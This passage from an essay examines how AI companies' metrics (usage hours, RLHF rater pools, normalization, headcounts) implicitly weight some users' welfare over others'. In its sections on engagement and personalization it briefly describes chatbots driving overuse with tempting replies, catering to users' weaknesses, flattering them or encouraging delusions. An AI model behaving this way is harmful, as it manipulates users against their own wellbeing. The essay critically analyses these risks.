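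Users and their habits also differ by country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In India, people aged 18 to 34 account for about 80% of use, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. People with typically feminine names send clearly more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil and Poland, while in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali use is heavily concentrated among people with masculine names. A worldwide total therefore gives women in Pakistan little weight, because they send few of their own country's messages and messages from other countries far outnumber theirs.

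### Who the raters are and what they want

Companies disclose much less about their raters than about their users. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the data for RLHF often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who don't represent the world's population, and that companies reveal little about how they carry out this training. To calculate how much weight a country or an income group has in a particular model, an outsider would need to know how many raters the company hired, where they live and how many comparisons each made. Pay could matter too, because raters paid by the comparison have a reason to hurry, and a rater who picks carelessly moves the fitted scores less than one who picks consistently.

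Academic surveys include more information about their participants. The PRISM dataset contains answers from 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. It is more diverse than most such datasets, but it averages only 20 people per country, and everyone in it speaks English. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language.

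PRISM asked people to write a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value in fewer than a quarter. People who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it, since the answers averaged about 40 words and most people probably put down whatever came to mind first. The percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately.

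Better evidence of conflict comes from people who asked for opposite things. Some wanted a model that behaves like a human, and others objected to that. Some wanted strict guardrails, which others saw as censorship. Even people who all wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. A single reward model has to trade these preferences off, and the result depends on how many raters of each kind the company hired.

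Some disagreements would disappear if a model could respond to context. Many people distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do when asked. For example, someone might want plain answers in general but a chatty character in a story. A rater who can only pick one of two answers can't express that preference.

It is less clear how much nationality matters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a newer project, the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good answers, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean answers adapted to the student. But another study they cite found that being male, young and highly educated was associated with a positive attitude to AI, and that national culture played a secondary role. If ratings of AI answers follow the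 same pattern, a company that recruited young graduates as raters in 50 countries would get less varied ratings than it might expect from so many countries.

### Ratings without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rating often doesn't express something the rater wants, especially when the question concerns values. The discussion so far has assumed that it does. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Many of these people seem to have had no opinion and to have answered because someone asked.

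A rater who gives a routine greeting a very different harm rating each time they see it probably has no view about it. Other raters have reasons, but which reasons come to mind depends on how the question is worded. Still others have firm views but interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent, but averaging their scores mixes answers to two questions.

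Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a set of judgments about harm. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their errors didn't cancel out over many raters as purely random errors would tend to.

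The result shows that it matters whom a company excludes, but not that the excluded people had no preferences. Removing any sizeable group with different views would also flip some close majorities. Excluding inconsistent raters gives them a weight of zero, although they may be inconsistent because they are tired or reading in a second language, and may have as much at stake in how a chatbot behaves as anyone else.

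Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to train on some wavering answers. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts, for example, may have a weak preference for it. They would trust a preference more if it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded and predicts what the person does. They accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, pass these tests. A company could check whether preferences last by showing raters some of the same questions again in a later session. This wouldn't reveal that the two raters read "helpful" differently, though, because each would repeat their own earlier answers.

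### Whether heavier use means greater benefit

A company could accept that heavy users are unusual and still argue that they deserve more weight because they gain more. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *AI for human agency*, where it says that power users can do more economically valuable work because they apply advanced features to more kinds of task. It also says that they use seven times as much computing as typical users, but computing is an input, so this doesn't measure how much they gain.

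The Copilot data offer some support. Heavy users were more likely than light users to complete their tasks, by 19 percentage points for summaries, 15 for translations and 8 for analysis. But a language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Conversations containing only a typed "Hi" from the user tended to count as incomplete, so the gap may partly reflect heavy users' habit of asking for something specific.

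Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate, based on experiments about what people would pay, that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. The total doesn't show how the gains divide between heavy and light users. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot also needs to know who would gain most from the change. Even if heavy users get most of the current gains, they may gain little from a slightly better version.

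Other evidence suggests that the heaviest users may be doing badly. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Whether people used voice or text made no difference.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that most participants in the month-long study used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, the minimum the researchers set, and a few used it far longer. When the researchers divided participants into ten equal groups by time spent, the groups with the most use socialized less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of problematic use.

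The researchers didn't decide how long each person used ChatGPT, so the study can't show that the extra hours caused these problems. Someone who is lonely or going through a breakup may use a chatbot more and would have had a bad month anyway. Heavy use might even have helped some of these people while still leaving them worse off than participants without such troubles. Each of the ten groups had only about 98 people, and some OpenAI staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The study also included no truly occasional users, because participants had to meet a daily minimum.

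Users' satisfaction in the moment doesn't settle the question either. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to judge from a person's next message whether they were pleased with an answer. Self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, had the highest ratio, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. In the OpenAI and MIT research, heavy users' conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names for the chatbot. Such conversations could score very well on satisfaction per message whether or not they were good for the person.

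Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can spend a long time on a website and get little from it. In their model, a person looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item there is a probability *q* that the person still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item was tempting enough to make them carry on without thinking. The average session then lasts

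1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

items. The first term is the number of items the person wanted, and the second is the number they looked at after they had had enough. Suppose each wanted item is worth 1.5 units of welfare, each unwanted one is worth nothing, and every item takes time that would have been worth 1 unit elsewhere.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
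|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| More worthwhile content | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More tempting content | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Still more tempting content | 0.75 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen sessions from 4 items to 5, but one makes the person better off and the other worse off. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both. If the company made the last version any more tempting, the person would do better to stay away, so session length could keep rising until the most engaged users suddenly quit. Something similar could happen with a chatbot that ends every answer with an inviting question.

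Experiments suggest that some social media use is unwanted. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues in which people induced to stop using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Because the experimenters decided who would stop, existing unhappiness is a less likely explanation than in the ChatGPT study. The result fits the idea that some use comes from a lack of self-control, but it doesn't show how many hours people would rather not have spent, or whether the same is true of chatbots.

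OpenAI could run a similar experiment on its heaviest users. Its safety researchers had suggested that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions. The company set the idea aside until reports emerged that some users had been severely affected. OpenAI could show the reminders to a random half of its heaviest users and survey both halves about their well-being a few months later. The survey would need to include people who had stopped using ChatGPT, since some of them might have gained the most from the reminders.

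## Whether a default metric is a judgment about comparing people

An experiment with break reminders could show whether ChatGPT's heaviest users are better off with them, but not whether OpenAI gives those users' welfare too much weight. The second question depends on how one measures a gain for one person against a gain for another, and one can't derive that measure from the company's decisions.

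### Why decisions don't reveal the scale

Doubling a person's utility numbers and halving their weight changes neither the weighted total nor any decision based on it, because (*w*/2) × 2*u* = *w* × *u*. In the earlier example, a decision-maker paid 10 to treat Carla, who gained 5, but not to treat Dev, so Carla's weight was above 2 and Dev's was below 0.5. If we multiply Carla's numbers by eight, her gain becomes 40 and her weight only has to exceed 0.25, so the decision-maker might be giving Dev more weight than Carla. Carla counts more than four times as much as Dev only if a unit of utility means the same for both of them.

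Claims about heavy users have the same weakness. An improvement might add three hours a week to a heavy user's time with an assistant and 0.1 hours to a light user's. If each of them gained one unit of welfare, a company that maximizes hours gives the heavy user's welfare 30 times the weight. If the heavy user gained 30 units and the light user one, the company weights their welfare equally, but the usage logs are the same in both cases.

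A critic can still identify some features of a metric without a common scale for comparing people's welfare. In the 100-user example, heavy users supplied 77% of the hours, regardless of how much they enjoyed them. Ben used the assistant less when it answered his tax questions faster, so his welfare has a negative weight under total hours, and no change of scale can make that weight positive.

The effect of switching metrics doesn't depend on how we scale each person's welfare either, because rescaling changes a person's weight under both metrics by the same factor. Say the same improvement adds 0.01 days of use a week for the heavy user, who comes almost every day anyway, and 0.1 days for the light user. The heavy user's response is 30 times the light user's in hours but a tenth of it in days, so switching from days to hours multiplies the heavy user's relative weight by 300. So we can prove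 that a company shifted weight towards heavy users even if we can't say whether they now have too much.

### What could serve as a common unit

Caradonna and Raines define a unit of utility as something one could add to any situation, such as a quantity of some good. People's utilities are comparable, in their sense, if adding *t* units raises everybody's utility by *t*, wherever they start. Everyone must want more of the unit, and adding the same amount to two options must never change which one a person prefers. The unit can also be a shift in a lottery's odds from bad prizes to good ones, as in one of their examples.

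Their paper doesn't discuss AI metrics, but one can apply its conditions to them. Hours of use fail, because Ben would rather spend less time on his taxes. Hours of free time do better, since nearly everyone wants more of them. But a busy person who prefers a short answer to a long conversation might prefer the conversation if they had ten more free hours a week.

Dollars fail in the same way when the amounts are large. Someone who would rather keep $20 than subscribe might subscribe after inheriting $100,000. Dollars may work for small amounts, because an extra $20 rarely changes what anybody wants. A company could then add up users' dollars consistently, but Caradonna and Raines say that comparable numbers need not match what people feel.

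Choice noise is harder to test because it is a property of how a rater chooses and can't be added to an answer. A test would need an improvement, such as an extra worked example, that every rater valued equally relative to their own noise. If Ann picked the improved answer 73% of the time and Ben picked it 88% of the time, the worked example would be worth one unit to Ann and two to Ben. A designer could still make the worked example the common unit by halving Ben's numbers, but the scale would then come from the example rather than the noise.

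A group has no common unit if no change to the present situation would please everyone, because then there is nothing that everyone wants more of. Other groups have several common units. For choices among gambles, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, Nash's product of gains and a sum in which everyone's utility has the same range all add up comparable utilities, but in different units. The choice of unit can determine which option is chosen. Suppose two people's utilities each run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. One option gives them 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 each. The unequal option has the higher sum, 1.1 to 1.0, but the equal option has the higher product, 0.25 to 0.18.

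Once someone has fixed the unit, they have little left to decide under the theory. Caradonna and Raines prove that anyone who accepts their versions of Arrow's conditions, treats everyone alike and uses only comparisons in that unit must add up the utilities with equal weights.

### Normalization and equal weights

Researchers who combine people's preferences often use a formula to put them on a common scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of numbers for how much they care about different criteria. It scales every list to the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) and then averages the lists. It notes that each person's numbers could instead be made to add up to 1.

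The choice can change the result. Suppose Ann cares only about criterion P, while Ben cares equally about P and Q.

| Scaling | Ann (P, Q) | Ben (P, Q) | Average (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.35 |
| Same sum | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 |

Suppose one policy improves P by 1 point and another improves Q by 2.7 points. Scaling everyone's numbers to the same sum favors the first policy, 0.75 to 0.68. Scaling them to the same Euclidean length favors the second, 0.95 to 0.85, because it gives Ben more influence for caring about two things.

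Another common formula sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is hard to believe if the wrong version means that one person misses a joke and another misses a correct diagnosis. Each person's scale also depends on which options are included. Suppose Ann's utility is 0 for version X and 1 for version Y, and the company adds version Z, which she rates at −9. Rescaling moves X up to 0.9 and leaves Y at 1, so her influence on the choice between X and Y falls by 90%, although she feels the same about both.

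Counting everyone equally still requires a judgment about how to compare people. Aouad and colleagues justify an unweighted sum with a version of Harsanyi's theorem that requires society to treat users symmetrically. But treating two users' numbers symmetrically is fair only if those numbers are already on the same scale.

### Inferring values from a policy

Researchers who are willing to assume a scale can learn a lot from decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households on condition that they kept up school attendance or visits to the doctor. Officials ranked households with a poverty score. The researchers modelled a household's priority as

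welfare weight × (gain from the programme + a constant),

where the gain combines consumption, child health and schooling, and the constant is the value of including a household whatever the measured effects.

The government had started the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages before extending it to 186 others, so the researchers could estimate how much different households gained. Indigenous households gained much more than otherwise similar ones, and their ranking, though 47% higher, didn't fully reflect this. The weights that best fit the ranking were 11.7% lower for them. Equal weights would have given them about four times the priority of similar households, compared with 1.5 times under the actual policy. After officials changed the score in 2003, the estimated weights no longer differed clearly.

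These estimates assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, in the same way for every household. Björkegren and colleagues show that an error in this assumption leads to errors in the weights. If officials give the same priority to two households that consume 100 and 200 pesos and each gain 10 pesos, the households have equal weights when the analyst measures gains in pesos, ignoring the constant. When the analyst uses logarithms, the poorer household's gain is about twice as large, so the same decision implies a weight about half as large.

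The method also gives no weight to outcomes the analyst leaves out, and it needs experimental data on the people a policy excludes as well as those it includes. An AI company with A/B tests would still need a separate measure of how users' lives went, such as a survey, because hours spent on the product can't be both the company's target and the proof that people gained.

### Whether optimizing a metric commits a company to weights

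Rosenfeld and Xu think a default metric is a judgment about comparing people, since even an unweighted average reflects a judgment about how to distribute benefits. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that when raters want different things, fitting a reward model also determines whose wishes prevail. Engineers usually describe the fitting as estimation, as though raters who disagree were making errors about a single correct answer. A company can't avoid this judgment by doing nothing, since keeping the current version favours the people who like it.

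This is right about the effects of a metric, but being committed to some set of weights doesn't mean very much, because one decision rules out few sets of weights. If a company chooses between two versions and its choice is better for even one user, a large enough weight on that user will justify it.

A series of decisions rules out more weights than a single decision does, and may rule out all of them. Suppose a company ships a change from which Ann gains 1 unit and Ben loses 2, then rejects a change from which Ann would have gained 3 and Ben would have lost 1. Shipping the first implies that Ann's weight is more than twice Ben's, while rejecting the second implies that it is less than a third of Ben's. Rescaling Ann's units can't remove the contradiction, because it changes her gains in both decisions by the same factor. Björkegren and colleagues suggest testing whether several policies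 fit the same weights. A company that changes its target every few months could easily fail this test, and it would then be wrong to say that the company held to any particular weighting.

### Metrics as business tools

A manager might reply that daily use is a business measure and that nobody at the company has a view about whose welfare matters more. Statisticians who give heavy users extra weight to reduce noise aren't saying that those users deserve it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, offer some philosophical support for this reply. They distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgments from the standard for judging its results. They also observe that raters often judge whether an answer is harmless or follows instructions, rather than what would be best for themselves. An average of such judgments therefore needn't measure anyone's welfare.

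But someone still has to check that the rule serves the standard. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The answers may accurately reflect what users would enjoy but still be a poor guide to what the company should build, because they leave out the copyright holders.

The manager's reply also fails to distinguish between acting as if one held a view, holding it and being answerable for it. A company acts as if heavy users mattered more when it makes the decisions that someone with that view would make, given some scale for people's gains. To hold the view, somebody has to believe it. Björkegren and colleagues note that a decision may come out of deliberation among many people rather than from a single policymaker. Joel Kaplan's reported objection that Sparing Sharing was unfair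 to Facebook's most dedicated users is evidence that he held a view about what those users deserved. An engineer who uses a pooled average because the software calculates it automatically has probably never formed such a view.

A person can be answerable for a decision without holding any such view. A driver who doesn't check the mirror needn't believe that cyclists matter less than other people, but he is answerable to a cyclist he hits because he could have looked and had good reason to. Similarly, an AI company is answerable for its metric if it could find out who loses from it and could reasonably use a different one. Within the company, responsibility falls mainly on the people who can change the metric. Kasy and Abebe connect that power to who owns and controls the data and the algorithm.

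Calling a metric a business tool is a good defence against the charge that the company thinks heavy users matter more, but it doesn't explain why the company should let hours of use decide what everyone gets.

### Use and payment as signs of how much people care

Defenders of hours and revenue can say that these metrics at least reflect how strongly people feel, because people could have used the time or money elsewhere, while clicking a thumbs-up takes almost no effort. Hours are also attractive because everyone has 168 of them a week, whereas incomes vary enormously.

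People give up different things to spend an hour with an assistant. A retired person might give up an hour of television, while a parent with two jobs gives up an hour of sleep. Both prefer the assistant to what they gave up, but this doesn't show which of them gains more.

Companies can also increase use without making it more valuable. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that when a platform profits from people's attention, users become a scarce resource, and the platform can get more of it by encouraging overuse. They compare this to what the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call phishing equilibria, in which firms profit from customers' psychological weaknesses. The poor outcomes among ChatGPT's heaviest users are a reason to take this possibility seriously, though the chatbot may not have caused them.

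People's behaviour is better evidence of what each of them prefers than of how much one benefits compared with another. If Ann can use either of two versions and keeps returning to the same one, she probably prefers it. To compare her with Ben, a company could give each of them 100 points to divide among possible improvements. This would remove the effects of money and free time, but the company would have to assume that 100 points are worth the same to both, so someone with one urgent need would get no more influence than someone with ten trivial wishes.

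### Counting heads or using only rankings

If comparisons of different people's welfare have no factual basis, as Robbins argued, a company might prefer to give each person one vote or to use only people's rankings. Votes also remove the reward for exaggeration. When a company adds up reported gains, someone who would gain 1 unit can claim 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model nobody can benefit from lying if a separate vote settles each of the assistant's choices, because a vote records only which option a person prefers. Following the wishes of one person picked at random also gives nobody a reason to lie.

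A headcount doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses, so it treats all gains and losses as equal in size. The result is the same as adding one unit for everyone who prefers the new version and subtracting one for everyone who prefers the old one. Someone who thinks gains can't be compared between people has no reason to trust that sum more than any other.

A better argument for equal votes is that they express equal standing, so each person gets the same say however much they have at stake. This is a moral reason, and most people would let a large enough difference in stakes override it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, one person finds it inconvenient to wear a mask, and another will fall severely ill unless the first wears one. Few people would want to settle that by a vote. Sen's point that rough comparisons are often enough applies here too.

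Arrow's theorem aside, a designer who uses only rankings still makes choices that affect which option wins. In the earlier example with three colours, the standard Bradley–Terry fit put red first, although three of the five raters preferred blue. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which puts blue first.

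That survey also warns that near-copies of an answer can change the scores. If the engineers in the example kept the split votes but added a rephrased version of blue that every rater ranked just below the original, blue would have 11 wins to red's 9 and move into first place, even though no rater had changed their mind.

### Personalization

If each person could have their own version of an assistant, the company might not need to compare anyone. Let *v*ᵢ be the version that person *i* receives. If it affects only that person, the weighted total is

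*w*₁*u*₁(*v*₁) + *w*₂*u*₂(*v*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*v*ₙ),

and the company can maximize it by giving everyone the version that is best for them. This is true for any positive weights, so nobody has to know what the weights are.

The argument fails when people share something, and users of a personalized assistant usually share an underlying model. Training that model to write better code takes data and effort that could have gone into improving its Swahili. Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a limited resource. When a model can't get every prediction right, the engineers' choice of model determines which users get correct ones.

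Computing power is limited too. Suppose a company has 10 units of it to divide between Ann and Ben. Each person's gain rises with the square root of the computing they get, but Ann gains twice as much as Ben from any amount. With equal weights, the best split gives Ann 8 units and Ben 2. Giving them 5 each is best only if Ben's weight is twice Ann's. An equal allowance for every user can therefore imply unequal weights on their welfare, though someone might still defend it as fair.

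Default settings raise a similar problem, because an assistant has to use some tone before it has any information about a new user. If 60 of 100 new users like a chatty style, 40 like a terse one, and half of each group never open the settings menu, a chatty default leaves 20 people with the wrong style and a terse default leaves 30. The terse default might still be better if the people who dislike chattiness dislike it much more than the others dislike terseness.

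Personalization can greatly reduce these conflicts, but it can't remove them. It will probably suit heavy users first, because the system has more data on them. The company also still has to choose what to maximize for each person. If it adapts Ann's assistant to whatever brings her back every day, it may be catering to her weaknesses, even though it never compares her with Ben.

### Agreed norms instead of summed preferences

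Tan and colleagues reject summed preferences as the goal of AI systems. They argue that any comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide, and that people are unlikely to agree on a single scale for ranking all consequences. They would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected could accept. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would respect its user's values and right to choose, but might refuse to help the user harm someone else. They favour the more demanding version of this view, in which developers must be able to justify the norms to each person affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

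Such norms could change whose judgments a company uses. The company might give copyright holders a veto over copying their work, or recruit raters from the groups that harmful answers would hurt most. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people may not agree on norms. They suggest using norms that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, or running separate systems where one group's system has little effect on anyone else. They expect agreeing on norms to be far easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences.

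This approach handles some questions better than any metric can. For example, a chatbot shouldn't encourage a user's delusions, no matter how many other users enjoy flattery, and we can defend that rule without adding up anyone's welfare.

But comparisons are still needed when people's interests conflict. Deciding whether a copyright holder's objection is reasonable requires considering how much the holder would lose from the copying and how much others would lose without it. Tan and colleagues also mention giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection, which requires knowing whose objection is strongest. Agreed norms may also permit several options. Versions A, B and C in the 100-user example could all be honest and harmless, and the company would still have to choose one.

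### What makes a default unexamined

A default metric is unexamined if nobody with the power to change it has both checked whom it favours relative to a plausible alternative and given a reason for accepting the result. A company can examine its metric and still choose badly. Mark Zuckerberg considered the influence of Facebook's hyperactive users when he weakened Sparing Sharing, so the weight given to those users was examined. An unexamined metric may be harmless if every plausible alternative would lead the company to choose the same version of its system, but the company wouldn't know that without checking.

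A company can also examine one aspect of a metric and miss another. For example, a team might choose a pooled average because it gives precise estimates, but never ask whether it favours heavy users over light ones. That part of the choice is then unexamined, however thorough the team's statistical analysis.

The check is possible without a common scale. In the 100-user example, the company could see that a different version comes out ahead on hours, on revenue and on a headcount, and then work out what would have to be true for a choice to be right. Nobody can measure exactly whether each heavy user has more than 8.5 times as much at stake as each of the 85 ordinary users, but managers can judge whether that is believable, and they can ask users.

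Björkegren and colleagues similarly asked 315 Mexican residents how they would divide money between hypothetical households, then compared the weights implied by the answers with those implied by the PROGRESA programme. They found a statistically detectable difference only for the age of the head of the household, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out other differences. Officials who saw both sets of weights and left the programme unchanged would have accepted its weights as their own.
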